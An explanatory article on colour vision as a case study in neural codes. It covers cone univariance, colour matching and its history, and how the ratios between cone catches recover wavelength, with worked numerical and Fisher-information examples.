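# Why one receptor's response is ambiguous and the ratios across receptors are informative: colour vision as a case study in reading neural codes

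## What do cones respond to, and what is a neural code?

Colour vision is the ability to distinguish lights by the wavelengths they contain, whatever their intensity. In humans it starts with three kinds of light-sensitive cells, called cones, in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A single cone gives the same response to many different lights, so the nervous system can distinguish colours only by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone.

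A neural code is the relation between the activity of nerve cells and the things in the world that this activity depends on. We know this relation only roughly for most cells, but for cones we know it well enough to work through numerical examples. Colour vision is therefore a good case for studying what we can infer from the activity of one cell and what we can infer only from several cells together.

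### Light and the three kinds of cone

A light can be described physically by its spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), which run from violet through blue, green and yellow to red. The orange-yellow light of glowing sodium is concentrated at 589 nm, so its spectrum is a single spike, and physicists call such light monochromatic. Sunlight contains every wavelength in the visible range. In the seventeenth century, Isaac Newton used prisms to isolate a narrow part of the sun's spectrum. He found that no further prism, coloured surface or coloured glass would change its hue, and that recombining the whole spectrum gave white (Mollon, 2003, *The Origins of Modern Color Science*).

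Recording a spectrum every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm takes 31 numbers, and in principle each can vary independently of the others.

The cones reduce this detail drastically. Each cone contains a pigment that absorbs light, and the three kinds of cone have different pigments. Mollon's review *Color Vision* (1982) puts the pigments' absorption peaks at about 420 nm (violet), 530 nm (green) and 560 nm (yellow-green), based on measurements of individual receptors from seven human retinas. The lens absorbs some of the violet light before it reaches the retina, so the first peak moves to about 440 nm when the light is measured at the front of the eye. The standard curves in Stockman's *Colour matching functions (and individual differences)* peak at 441, 541 and 566 nm. Round values of 430, 530 and 560 nm are close enough for most purposes.

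A peak is one point on the cone's spectral sensitivity curve, which shows how likely the cone is to absorb an arriving photon (the smallest packet of light) at each wavelength. The number of photons the cone absorbs in a given time is its quantum catch. The cone's response depends on this number and not on the wavelengths of the absorbed photons, a principle physiologists call univariance.

The three curves are broad and overlap. Two of the peaks lie only 30 nm apart in a visible range of 300 nm, so almost any light that excites one of those two kinds of cone also excites the other. The old names "blue", "green" and "red" cone are therefore misleading. Mollon writes that the habit of using them "misleads equally the trusting student and the unguarded expert", and he uses short-, middle- and long-wavelength (S, M and L) cones instead. "Red cone" is the most misleading of the old names. The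 L cone's peak is in the yellow-green, 110 nm from the red light of the lithium line at 670 nm. An L cone responds to yellow, green and white light, and it responds more strongly to yellow-green than to a red of the same intensity, so activity in a "red cone" usually does not mean that the light is red.

### Matching one light with three others

Most of what people knew about the cones before about 1980 came from colour-matching experiments, which don't measure the cones directly. An observer looks at a small disc of light. One half shows a test light, which may have any spectrum, and the other half shows a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries. The observer adjusts the intensity of each primary until the two halves look the same. Three primaries are enough for a person with normal colour vision to match any test light.

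This holds under three conditions. The two halves must have the same surroundings, since a dark or bright surround changes how a light looks. No primary can be matched by a mixture of the other two. The observer must be free to move one of the primaries to the test side.

That last condition sounds like cheating, and an example helps. Suppose the primaries are a red, a green and a blue, and the test light is a monochromatic yellow. Red and green together give a yellow, but a paler one than the test, and no setting of the controls makes it vivid enough. If the observer adds a little of the blue primary to the test light, the test becomes paler too, and now the halves can match:

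Y + *b*B = *r*R + *g*G

Here "=" means "looks the same as", and the small letters are the settings of the controls. Moving the blue term across gives Y = *r*R + *g*G − *b*B, so three numbers still describe the yellow, although one of them is negative.

Three kinds of cone explain the result completely. Two lights that fall on neighbouring patches of retina will match if they produce the same quantum catch in the L cones, the same in the M cones and the same in the S cones. Write L_R for the catch that one unit of the red primary produces in the L cones, L_T for the catch that the test light produces there, and so on for the other lights and cones. A match then requires:

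- *r*·L_R + *g*·L_G + *b*·L_B = L_T
- *r*·M_R + *g*·M_G + *b*·M_B = M_T
- *r*·S_R + *g*·S_G + *b*·S_B = S_T

These are three equations with three unknowns. They have exactly one solution as long as no primary can be matched by a combination of the other two. A negative value in the solution means that the primary has to move to the other half of the display. With two primaries, the observer has too few controls to match most lights, while with four, many settings work. The two halves don't need to have the same spectrum to satisfy the equations, and usually they don't. Lights that match despite having different spectra are called metamers.

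Arguing from colour matches back to three kinds of cone is less secure. The matches alone show that the description of the light is reduced to three numbers somewhere between the light and the observer's judgement of "same", but they do not show where. They also do not give the shapes of the three sensitivity curves, because the curves overlap and no primary excites only one kind of cone. Mollon therefore separates the fact of trichromacy (three lights are enough) from the trichromatic theory (there are three kinds of receptor). The theory that explained the fact came more than a century after the first clear statements of it.

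### How three receptors came out of the matches

Painters and printers were the first to find that three primary colours could be mixed to make a wide range of others. Jacques Christophe Le Blon secured a patent in London in 1719 for colour prints made with three inks, and in 1758 the astronomer Tobias Mayer set out a triangle of 91 colours mixed from red, yellow and blue. Mixing pigments differs from mixing lights, since each pigment removes light that the other might have reflected, but three primaries seemed to be enough for both. Physicists found this hard to reconcile with Newton's continuous spectrum, which had endlessly many kinds of ray. *The evolution of concepts of color vision* (Lee, 2008) describes how those who took the mixing results seriously often concluded that light itself must come in three kinds.

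They lacked the idea of a receptor tuned to part of the spectrum. They usually assumed that light set the nerves of the eye vibrating and that the vibrations passed unchanged to the brain. If so, nothing in the eye could impose a limit of three. George Palmer, a London glass-seller, came close in 1777 when he proposed three kinds of particle in the retina, but he thought that light also came in three kinds, one for each kind of particle.

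Thomas Young accepted that the spectrum is continuous and proposed that the three primary colours come from the eye. In *On the Theory of Light and Colours*, a lecture of November 1801, he argued this partly because he doubted that each sensitive point of the retina had room for "an infinite number of particles", one for every possible vibration. He therefore supposed a limited number, "for instance" three, each of which responds most to its own frequency and less to others nearby. A green light with a frequency between two of these would move two sorts of particle equally and have the same effect as a mixture of two lights. Young first chose red, yellow and blue, and later changed them to red, green and violet. The passage does not mention matching experiments and gives the number three only as an example, so it is a little generous to say that he inferred three receptors from colour matching,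 though he had very probably heard about Mayer's work as a student in Göttingen.

*The Young-(Helmholtz)-Maxwell Theory of Color Vision* (Heesen, 2015) describes a good objection that Young's theory then had to survive. In 1852 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz mixed red and green light from the spectrum and got a yellow duller than the yellow in the spectrum. He argued that if yellow light looks yellow because it excites the red and green receptors together, then a mixture of red and green light should look exactly the same. It didn't, so he concluded that Young was wrong.

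James Clerk Maxwell, then in his early twenties, drew the opposite conclusion three years later. Young had supposed that a monochromatic light excites one or two receptors, but Maxwell proposed that every light excites all three to different degrees. Green light then slightly excites the violet receptor too, so a mixture of red and green looks paler than pure yellow. This paleness had been taken to refute the theory, but it supported the theory once Maxwell accepted that the receptors' response curves overlap.

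In *Experiments on Colour, as perceived by the Eye, with remarks on Colour-Blindness*, Maxwell also reported measurements. He put discs of painted paper on a spinning top, slotted together so that he could expose any sector of each, and spun them fast enough for the colours to blend. In one match, 37 parts in a hundred of vermilion, 27 of ultramarine and 36 of emerald green gave the same grey as 28 parts of white and 72 of black. Some colour-blind observers needed one paper fewer. One of them accepted a full red as equal to 19 parts of green, 5 of blue and 76 of black, a mixture that looks dark blue-green to people with normal colour vision. This is what should happen if colour vision depends on three receptors and such people lack one. It is hard to explain if the number three comes from the light, since the light was the same for everybody.

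By 1860 Maxwell had built an instrument that matched daylight with three monochromatic lights, and he had plotted how much of each primary it took to match every part of the spectrum. His *On the Theory of Compound Colours* credits Young with the idea that the sense of sight determines the three elements of colour as much as anything outside us does. Helmholtz accepted the revised theory in 1860 and illustrated it with three overlapping curves that he had not measured. Textbooks have long called it the Young–Helmholtz theory. Heesen argues that Helmholtz most likely took the decisive change from Maxwell, and the dates clearly support this.

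Maxwell also saw how to get the sensitivity curves from colour matches, by comparing people who have all three receptors with people who lack one. The colours that only the second group confuse reveal the missing receptor. The method is still in use. Stockman and Sharpe (2000), in *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones*, measured the sensitivity of M cones in nine people without working L cones and of L cones in twenty people without working M cones, after genetic tests had established which kind each person lacked. By then, direct measurements of light absorption and electrical responses in single cones had confirmed that there are three kinds.

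### Units, populations and codes

A *unit* is one element whose activity can be read as a single number, such as an L cone, a neuron in the brain or an artificial neuron in a computer model. That number is the unit's *response*, usually called its *activation* if the unit is artificial. A unit's *tuning* is how its response changes as some property of the input changes; the spectral sensitivity of an L cone describes its tuning to wavelength. A *population* is a set of units read together, such as neighbouring cones in the retina, one L, one M and one S, whose responses form a list of three numbers.

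A lift's floor indicator can use either of two kinds of code. Suppose a building has eight floors, numbered 0 to 7, and the indicator has one lamp for each floor. A passenger who sees lamp 5 lit knows the floor without looking at the other lamps. This is a *local code*, in which one unit's activity can be interpreted alone. Now suppose the indicator has three lamps, worth 4, 2 and 1, and the floor number is the sum of the lit ones. Floor 5 lights the lamps worth 4 and 1. A passenger who can see only the lamp worth 4, and sees it lit, knows only that the lift is at floor 4, 5, 6 or 7. This is a *distributed code*, in which one unit's activity has a definite interpretation only together with the activity of the others.

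Definitions of local and distributed neural codes vary. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Geoffrey Hinton describes a local code as dedicating one neuron to each thing. Tony Plate's 2002 encyclopedia entry, reproduced on a Lifeboat Foundation blog page (2012), counts a code as distributed if each neuron takes part in representing more than one concept. The entry treats this as equivalent to Simon Thorpe's criterion that nobody can interpret activity in one neuron in isolation. Thorpe's criterion is more useful here because it concerns what a reader of the code can conclude.

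A code is local or distributed only with respect to a particular property, and the same unit can be part of a local code for one property and a distributed code for another. In his lecture, Hinton asks whether the brain has a neuron for the combination "big, yellow, Volkswagen". With 3 sizes, 10 colours and 20 makes of car, one unit per combination would take 600 units, while one unit per size, colour and make would take 33. In the second scheme, we can read the car's colour from the "yellow" unit alone, but we can't tell which car it is. Cones are similar. An L cone occupies one spot in the retina, so its response alone is evidence of light from one small part of the scene, but that response isn't enough to identify the light's wavelength.

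Researchers have long disagreed about how much the brain relies on each kind of code. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe discusses the most famous example, a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother, however she appears, and to nothing else. He notes that some recordings from human patients seem to show cells of roughly this sort. The dispute often confuses whether a unit responds strongly to something with whether that thing is the only likely cause of the response. For example, an L cone responds very strongly to yellow-green light, but a strong L cone response is poor evidence that the light is yellow-green.

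For any unit, we can ask which properties of the input someone who knows its tuning could work out from its response alone, and which would also require the responses of other units. For a cone, the property of interest is wavelength, but the cone's response also depends on intensity.

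## Why can one cone not tell a change of wavelength from a change of intensity?

If an M cone's response to a light falls by half, the light may have dimmed, or its wavelength may have changed to one that the cone absorbs less well. The response alone does not show which happened. The steps from a photon's arrival at the cone to the electrical response explain why.

### From photon to response

A photon that reaches a cone travels down the cone's outer segment, a thin cylinder full of pigment molecules. The photon may cross the whole cylinder without being absorbed. Its wavelength determines the chance that a pigment molecule absorbs it.

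An absorbed photon can change the shape of the pigment molecule, and the altered molecule sets off the electrical signal. *Photoreceptors*, a chapter of an online textbook on visual computing, puts the probability of this change at about two-thirds across the visible spectrum. Each altered molecule adds the same amount to the signal, whatever the photon's wavelength.

A cone's response to an absorbed photon does not depend on the photon's wavelength, even though photons of different wavelengths carry different amounts of energy. A violet-blue photon at 450 nm has about 1.4 times the energy of a red one at 650 nm. The molecule that absorbs the photon either changes shape or does not, and any surplus energy ends up as heat. The reactions that follow therefore start from the same altered molecule in both cases.

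The British physiologist William Rushton gave the standard statement of univariance in *Pigments and signals in colour vision* (1972). A receptor's output, he wrote, "depends upon its quantum catch, but not upon what quanta are caught" (quanta here are photons). We can write this as two steps:

*Q* = Σ *I*(λ) · *s*(λ)

*R* = *f*(*Q*)

Here *I*(λ) is the number of photons arriving at wavelength λ, *s*(λ) is the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength, and Σ sums their products over all wavelengths. The total *Q* is the quantum catch. The function *f* turns the catch into the response *R*, and a larger catch never gives a smaller response. Because the contributions of all wavelengths are added together before *f* applies, *R* can depend on the light only through *Q*.

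### Recordings from cones

In *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis*, Baylor, Nunn and Schnapf (1987) found that the height and time course of a cone's response to a flash both depended on the number of photons absorbed and not on their wavelength. They checked the time course because the response lasts for a fraction of a second, so wavelength might have affected its timing without changing its height. They drew the outer segment of a single cone into a glass pipette and measured the electric current through it as they flashed lights of different wavelengths. They obtained sensitivity curves from 5 S cones, 20 M cones and 16 L cones.

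Monkey cones of the same kind had nearly identical curves, with a standard deviation of less than 1.5 nm in their position along the spectrum. The curves also predicted colour matches that human observers had made in the 1950s. This is good evidence that univariance in single cells underlies the matching equations, although the cells and the observers belonged to different species.

Neighbouring cones might still have influenced the recordings. *Visual transduction in cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis* (Schnapf, Nunn and colleagues, 1990) compared responses to a spot of light 300 micrometres wide with responses to light confined to the outer segment. The responses were similar, which suggests that other cells contributed little.

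Schnapf and colleagues also measured *f*. In dim light the effects of single photons simply added up, each changing the current by about 30 femtoamperes (a femtoampere is a millionth of a billionth of an ampere). In brighter flashes the response grew more slowly. It reached half its maximum when a flash had altered roughly 650 pigment molecules, and eventually it levelled off. A fair approximation is

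*R* = *R*_max · (1 − e^(−*kQ*))

where *R*_max is the largest response the cone can give and *k* is a constant that differs from cell to cell. Some cones levelled off more gently than this.

Physiologists rely on univariance whenever they measure a cone's sensitivity curve this way. The textbook chapter *Photoreceptors* explains the method with measurements that Baylor and Hodgkin made on a turtle cone in 1973. They plotted the cone's response against intensity at 644 nm and at 539 nm. On a logarithmic intensity scale, the two curves had almost the same shape, and a sideways shift of 1.27 units brought them together. The cone therefore needed about 19 times (10^1.27) as many photons at 539 nm as at 644 nm to give the same response, whether that response was weak or strong. There would be no reason to expect a single factor if photons of the two wavelengths acted differently after absorption.

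Researchers still sort cones this way. *cAMP-Mediated Modulation of Functions of Green- and Blue-Sensitive Cones in Zebrafish* identifies each cone's type from its responses to blue, green and red flashes of varying intensity. This works because the researchers know the wavelength and intensity of every flash, which an animal's brain does not.

Two decades before the monkey recordings, Naka and Rushton's *S-potentials from colour units in the retina of fish (Cyprinidae)* (1966) reported a similar result. They recorded slow voltage changes in the retina of the tench, from cells that received signals from more than one kind of cone. Different kinds of cone pushed the voltage in opposite directions. By adding a steady background light, Naka and Rushton found parts of the spectrum in which only one kind of cone affected the voltage. Within those parts, any light could replace any other without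 changing the response, provided their energies were in a fixed ratio. This evidence is less direct than the monkey recordings because the signals had already passed from the cones to other cells. The pigments were also harder to identify, since their "red" pigment peaked at 680 nm, whereas earlier measurements of the pigment in red cones had put the peak at 620 nm.

### Two lights with the same catch

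Consider an M cone and two lights, a blue-green light A and an orange light B. Suppose the cone's sensitivity is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, on a scale where its sensitivity at the best wavelength is 1. These are round numbers for illustration. If A has an intensity of 100 and B has an intensity of 200, the catches are:

- A: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- B: 0.4 × 200 = 80

Replacing A with B changes the light from blue-green to orange and doubles its intensity, but the M cone's response stays exactly the same. (The L and S cones do respond differently to the two lights.)

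A change in the response is ambiguous because either a change of intensity or a change of wavelength could cause it. With the same numbers, A at an intensity of 100 gives a catch of 80. The catch would fall to 40 if A were dimmed to 50, since 0.8 × 50 = 40, or if A were replaced with B at an intensity of 100, since 0.4 × 100 = 40.

There is nothing special about these two lights. For any catch *Q*, a light of wavelength λ will produce it at the intensity

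*I* = *Q* / *s*(λ)

and this has a solution wherever the sensitivity is above zero. A light that the cone absorbs poorly just has to be brighter. Zhu (2025), in *Lecture 6*, a university lecture on colour vision, gives an example with realistic sensitivities for an L cone. All four of these lights produce the same response:

| Wavelength | Relative sensitivity of the L cone | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
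| 465 nm (blue) | 0.08 | 12.5 W |
| 570 nm (yellow-green) | 1 | 1 W |
| 630 nm (red) | 0.4 | 2.5 W |
| 705 nm (deep red) | 0.004 | 250 W |

Zhu measures lights by their power instead of by their number of photons, and the sensitivities allow for this.

So far each light has had a single wavelength, and most lights outside the laboratory are mixtures. Half of A's original intensity together with half of B's gives the M cone 40 + 40 = 80 again. In general, *a* units of A and *b* units of B will give a catch of 80 whenever

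0.8*a* + 0.4*b* = 80

This holds for every *a* between 0 and 100, with *b* = 200 − 2*a*. A spectrum recorded every 10 nm contains 31 numbers, and the cone's response fixes only one weighted sum of them. Thirty of the numbers can still vary, as long as no intensity is negative.

### Could a better cone avoid the problem?

A more sharply tuned cone would still confuse wavelength with intensity. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* describes three lights that excite a receptor equally. Two lie on either side of the receptor's peak, where its sensitivity is half the maximum, and the third lies at the peak with half the intensity of the other two. If the sensitivity curve were narrower, the outer two lights would have to be closer together, but all three would still excite the receptor equally. Lights further from the peak could also produce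 the same response, though they would have to be brighter than with the broader curve.

A cone that absorbed nothing outside a 10 nm band would do better at identifying wavelength, because any response above background noise would show that the light contained wavelengths in that band. But within the band, the cone would still confuse wavelength with intensity, and its response would give no information about the rest of the spectrum. An eye would need about thirty such kinds of cone to cover the visible range.

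Changing the response curve does not help either. Two lights that each produce a catch of 80 give the same response, *f*(80), whatever the shape of *f*. Someone who knew *f* perfectly could work out the catch from the response, but not the wavelength and intensity that produced it. Even working out the catch becomes difficult at high intensities, because the curve flattens and very different catches give almost the same response. A non-linear curve would help only if it acted on each wavelength separately before the sum, and recordings from single cones show no sign of that.

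Measuring the response more precisely would not remove the ambiguity either. Cones are noisy even in complete darkness, where Schnapf and colleagues found fluctuations as large as those that about 2,400 altered pigment molecules per second would cause. Without this noise, we could establish that the catch was 80 and not 79 or 81, but we still could not tell which of the lights that produce a catch of 80 was present. Photons arrive at random, so the catch varies from moment to moment even in a steady light. This variation does not help identify the light, because for ordinary light its amount also depends only on the average catch.

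Knowing something about the light in advance does help. If we know that the light is either A or B and that its intensity is 100, a catch of 80 means A and a catch of 40 means B. In Oxford University Press's online exercise *The Principle of Univariance*, the advance knowledge is weaker. No light can exceed 90% intensity, and the simulated cone is most sensitive at 550 nm. A medium response is ambiguous because 500 nm at 90%, 550 nm at 70% and 600 nm at 90% can all produce it. The highest response can come only from 550 nm, but without the cap on intensity, a bright enough light at 500 nm could produce it too.

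Usually we know at best that some lights are more common than others. If A and B occur equally often, and each has an intensity of 100 three-quarters of the time and 200 the rest of the time, a catch of 80 can come from A at 100 (probability ½ × ¾ = 0.375) or from B at 200 (probability ½ × ¼ = 0.125). The first is three times as likely, so A is the better guess, and it will be wrong one time in four. The cone's response rules out A at 200 and B at 100, but it can't distinguish A at 100 from B at 200, so the three-to-one odds come entirely from what we assumed about intensities.

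### Seeing with one kind of receptor

In dim light, people regularly see with only one kind of receptor, the rods, which stop signalling changes in most daylight. All human rods have the same pigment, and they obey univariance as cones do. Mollon therefore says that any single class of cone is as colour-blind as the rods.

The univariance formula predicts that an eye with one kind of receptor needs only one primary for colour matching, because the three matching equations reduce to one. Hanover College has an online simulation of such an eye, in which the user makes two patches of different wavelengths look identical by adjusting the intensity of one. An observer who can do this for any pair of wavelengths has no colour vision in the ordinary sense.

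Yet people report colours in light so dim that only their rods respond. In *The color of night*, Pokorny, Lutze and colleagues (2006) asked four observers to sort 24 pieces of coloured paper into groups and name the colour of each group. There were three shades each of red, pink, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple and grey. The experimenters lowered the illumination in steps from 10 lux, a dim room, to 0.0003 lux, roughly a dark night without a moon. Above 0.32 lux, the observers named nearly all the papers correctly. At the three lowest levels, where presumably only rods were working, they still used colour names, but chose them according to how light or dark each paper was to the rods. Three observers called the lighter papers green or blue-green, and the fourth called them blue or colourless. All four called darker papers red or orange, and used "black" for papers too dark to see.

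With few exceptions, the observers gave the two lighter grey papers blue-green names and called the darkest one red or orange, if it was light enough for them to see. These papers differed mainly in how much light they reflected, so the observers were using differences in intensity to name colours.

Pokorny and colleagues speculate that the visual system estimates the probable colour from past experience of natural scenes. This makes some sense because rods absorb red light poorly, so red objects tend to look dark in rod vision. In daylight the lightest red paper was about 35% as bright as the brightest paper in the set, but for rod vision it was only about 10% as bright as the brightest. Two control experiments give the idea some support. When observers saw the papers one at a time at the lowest light level, they called every visible one blue-green, so seeing red or orange depended on comparison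 with lighter papers nearby. Observers still saw red or orange in the dark when the red, orange and pink papers were removed from the whole experiment, so they were not simply remembering papers they had seen in brighter light. However, the observers were the four authors, and the experiment did not test where the supposed prior knowledge comes from. The results fit univariance well, and learned guesses are a plausible but unproven explanation for the colours.

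Dim light alone does not prevent colour vision. Milius reports in *Science News* that hawkmoths can distinguish colours in light as dim as starlight, when humans have to rely on their rods. Conversely, complete achromats, who usually have no working cones, see with their rods alone at every light level and so lack colour vision even in full daylight. One of them, the vision scientist Knut Nordby, described his own experience in *Vision in a Complete Achromat*.

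Another rare group, blue-cone monochromats, have rods and S cones but no working L or M cones. In bright light they depend on the S cones and cannot separate wavelength from intensity. In twilight their rods and S cones both respond, and the two have different sensitivity curves. Reitner, Sharpe and Zrenner reported in *Nature* in 1991 that blue-cone monochromats can then distinguish some wavelengths. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that their colour vision is better in twilight than in bright light.

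## How do the ratios between cones recover what one cone loses?

The M cone could not distinguish the blue-green light A at an intensity of 100 from the orange light B at an intensity of 200, because both gave it a catch of 80. L and S cones next to it receive the same light but have different sensitivities. With round numbers for all three kinds of cone, the example becomes:

| | L cone | M cone | S cone |
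|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity to B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Catch from A at 100 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Catch from B at 200 | 160 | 80 | 0 |

The L cone's catch is four times as large for B as for A. As with the M cone, its catch alone can't identify the light, since A at an intensity of 400 would also give the L cone a catch of 160. But A at 400 would raise the M cone's catch to 320, so A cannot produce B's combination of an L catch of 160 and an M catch of 80 at any intensity.

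For A at any intensity *I*, the ratio of the two catches is

L/M = 0.4*I* / 0.8*I* = 0.5

and for B the same calculation gives 2. Intensity multiplies both catches, so it cancels. The ratio also explains a fall in the M cone's catch from 80 to 40. If A has dimmed to an intensity of 50, the L cone's catch is 20 and the ratio is still 0.5. If B at an intensity of 100 has replaced A, the L cone's catch is 80 and the ratio is 2.

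Once we know which light it is, either catch gives the intensity. An M catch of 80 means an intensity of 80/0.8 = 100 for A and 80/0.4 = 200 for B. If we know that the light is A or B, two cones of different kinds are therefore enough to determine both which light it is and how intense it is, which one cone cannot do. The same reasoning applies if we know only that the light has a single wavelength, because the two catches supply two equations for two unknowns, wavelength and intensity.

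The ratio of the electrical responses is less constant than the ratio of the catches, because each cone's response levels off in bright light. In an approximate response curve for monkey cones, the response reaches half its maximum at a catch of about 650. For A at an intensity of 100, the L and M responses are 4.2% and 8.2% of the maximum, a ratio of 0.51. At an intensity of 10,000, both exceed 98% and the ratio is 0.99. The ratio for B at that intensity would be 1.01, so a little noise would hide the difference between A and B.

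### Shares and the triangle

Three kinds of cone give several ratios, and some involve division by zero (M/S for light B, for example). Dividing each catch by the total is simpler. The L cone's *share* is L/(L+M+S), and the M and S cones' shares are defined the same way. The L, M and S shares are 0.308, 0.615 and 0.077 for light A, and 0.667, 0.333 and 0 for light B. The shares determine every ratio and, like the ratios, do not change with intensity.

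The shares add up to 1, so any two determine the third, and we can plot all three as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a light that only one kind of cone absorbs. B lies two-thirds of the way along the side from the M corner to the L corner. A lies just inside the triangle, nearer to M. Brightening or dimming a light does not move its point. A mixture of two lights lies on the straight line between their points, closer to the light that contributes more to the total catch.

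*Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* (Christenson, Mousavi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction for other species. The triangle becomes a line for mice, which have two types of receptor, and a tetrahedron for zebrafish, which have four. Colour scientists call numbers of this kind chromaticity coordinates, which the glossary of Brainard and Stockman's *Colorimetry* defines as values "normalized to sum to unity".

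### The same example with measured sensitivities

Stockman and Sharpe tabulated the sensitivities of the three kinds of human cone every 5 nm, scaling each curve to a peak of 1. Their measurements became the basis of the international standard curves in 2006. At 500 nm (blue-green), the L, M and S sensitivities are 0.328, 0.464 and 0.109. At 600 nm (orange), they are 0.790, 0.302 and 0.00001.

A 500 nm light at an intensity of 100 and a 600 nm light at an intensity of about 154 both give the M cone a catch of 46.4. The L cone's catches are 33 and 121, so L/M is 0.71 for the first light and 2.6 for the second. The measured curves therefore show the same pattern as the invented ones, though the ratios differ slightly less.

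The table also shows how the ratios change along the spectrum:

| Wavelength | L/M | S/M |
|---|---|---|
| 420 nm | 0.89 | 20 |
| 450 nm | 0.60 | 8.9 |
| 460 nm | 0.58 | 5.5 |
| 470 nm | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| 500 nm | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 535 nm | 0.89 | 0.007 |
| 600 nm | 2.6 | 0.00004 |

L/M alone does not always identify the wavelength. It is 0.89 for both violet light at 420 nm and green light at 535 nm, and only the S cones distinguish them. Between 450 and 470 nm, L/M hardly changes, while S/M falls by two-thirds. At 600 nm the S cones are almost useless, since on this scale an S cone absorbs one photon for every 22,000 that an M cone absorbs, which leaves only L/M.

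### How precisely can the ratios identify a wavelength?

Photons arrive independently and at random, so the number a cone catches follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean catch is 5,000 photons, the standard deviation is √5,000, or about 71. The ratios between cones therefore vary too, which makes two wavelengths with nearly the same ratios hard to tell apart.

We can calculate how hard this is. When a light of wavelength λ and intensity *I* falls on a patch of retina, the mean total catch of the cones of one type in the patch is *I* · *s*(λ), where *s* now reflects both the number of those cones and the sensitivity of each. The slope of *s*, its change per nanometre, is *s*′. In the sums below, Σ adds over cone types.

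Start with the easier case, in which we know the intensity. If the wavelength increases by 1 nm, the mean catch of each type changes by *I* · *s*′. Random variation has a standard deviation of √(*I* · *s*). Dividing the change by the standard deviation and squaring gives *I* · *s*′²/*s*, which measures how clearly that type of cone registers the change. The types absorb photons independently, so we can add their contributions:

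information with *I* known = *I* · Σ *s*′²/*s*

Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. With plenty of photons, the best possible estimate of the wavelength has a variance of about 1 divided by the information, and the square root of that variance is the typical error in nanometres. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (da Fonseca and Samengo, 2016) uses the same formula and explains why it sets a limit. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem in statistics, no method of estimating the wavelength from the catches can have a smaller variance if it is right on average.

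Usually we don't know the intensity, and then a change of intensity can imitate part of the effect of a change of wavelength. If the intensity changes by a fraction *g*, each catch changes by *g* · *I* · *s*. The closest imitation of a 1 nm change is the value of *g* that makes the remaining difference as small as possible compared with the noise. That difference, squared and added up as before, is

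*I* · Σ (*s*′ − *g* · *s*)²/*s*

It is smallest when *g* = Σ*s*′/Σ*s*. Substituting this value gives

information with *I* unknown = *I* · [ Σ *s*′²/*s* − (Σ *s*′)²/Σ *s* ]

The subtracted term is the information we lose by not knowing the intensity. For a single type of cone, the bracket is *s*′²/*s* − *s*′²/*s* = 0. One type of cone therefore gives no information about wavelength when the intensity is unknown, however many photons it absorbs.

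The formula also makes exact the claim that the ratios carry the information. Imagine learning the catches in two stages, first the total number of absorbed photons and then how they divide among the types of cone. The total by itself says nothing about wavelength if the intensity could be anything, because any total can arise at any visible wavelength. How the photons divide depends only on the shares. If *p* is the share of one type and *p*′ is its slope, each absorbed photon contributes Σ *p*′²/*p* of information. There are *I* · Σ*s* absorbed photons on average, and multiplying the two gives

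*I* · Σ*s* · Σ *p*′²/*p*

Substituting *p* = *s*/Σ*s* turns this into exactly the formula for unknown intensity. When the intensity is unknown, all the remaining information about wavelength is in the shares *p*.

### Two worked cases

If we consider only L and M cones, with *s* = 0.5 for both and *I* = 10,000, each type has a mean catch of 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 71.

Suppose the wavelength lies between the two peaks, so that the L curve rises by 0.01 per nanometre while the M curve falls by 0.01. A 1 nm increase adds 100 photons to the L catch and takes 100 from the M catch. No change of intensity can imitate this, because it would raise both catches or lower both. The slopes add up to zero, the subtracted term vanishes, and the information is

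10,000 × (0.0001/0.5 + 0.0001/0.5) = 4

The typical error is 1/√4 = 0.5 nm. It would be the same if we knew the intensity.

Now suppose both curves are falling, with slopes of −0.010 for L and −0.012 for M. A 1 nm increase lowers the catches by 100 and 120. Dimming the light by 2.2% lowers both by 110, which is almost the same. The remaining differences are 10 photons in each catch, against a standard deviation of 71. In the formula,

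10,000 × (0.000488 − 0.000484) = 0.04

and the typical error is 1/√0.04 = 5 nm. If we knew the intensity, it would be 1/√4.88, or about 0.45 nm.

We get the same answers from the L cones' share of the absorbed photons. When the cones absorb about 10,000 photons, half of them in the L cones, this share varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.005. It changes by 0.01 per nanometre where the two sensitivity curves slope in opposite directions and by 0.001 per nanometre where both fall. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to a wavelength change of 0.5 nm in the first case and 5 nm in the second.

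Both curves were steep in both cases, but the error was ten times larger in the second case because the curves fell at nearly the same rate.

### Does the calculation describe human observers?

To measure wavelength discrimination, an experimenter shows an observer two half-discs of light, each of a single wavelength, and finds the smallest wavelength difference the observer notices. This threshold forms a W-shaped curve when plotted against wavelength. Da Fonseca and Samengo compiled data from nine observers, all of whom had a high threshold at both ends of the spectrum and a smaller peak at about 550 nm.

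The procedure affects the result. York University's *Wavelength Discrimination* describes W. D. Wright and F. H. G. Pitt's 1934 measurements, in which the two halves had equal brightness. The observer then had to decide whether any visible difference was in hue or brightness. In 1970, Joel Pokorny and Vivianne Smith avoided this decision by having observers adjust the intensity of one half to try to match the other. The threshold was the smallest difference in wavelength for which no intensity produced a match. This procedure corresponds to the case of unknown intensity in the formula.

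*Human Wavelength Discrimination of Monochromatic Light Explained by Optimal Wavelength Decoding* (Zhaoping, Geisler and May, 2011) used the formula to predict the thresholds of Pokorny and Smith's four observers. It took the cones' sensitivity curves from earlier work, assumed that 60% of the cones were L, 30% M and 10% S, and allowed for the short-wavelength light that the lens and other parts of the eye absorb. The only free parameter was the effective intensity, which moves the whole predicted curve up or down without changing its shape.

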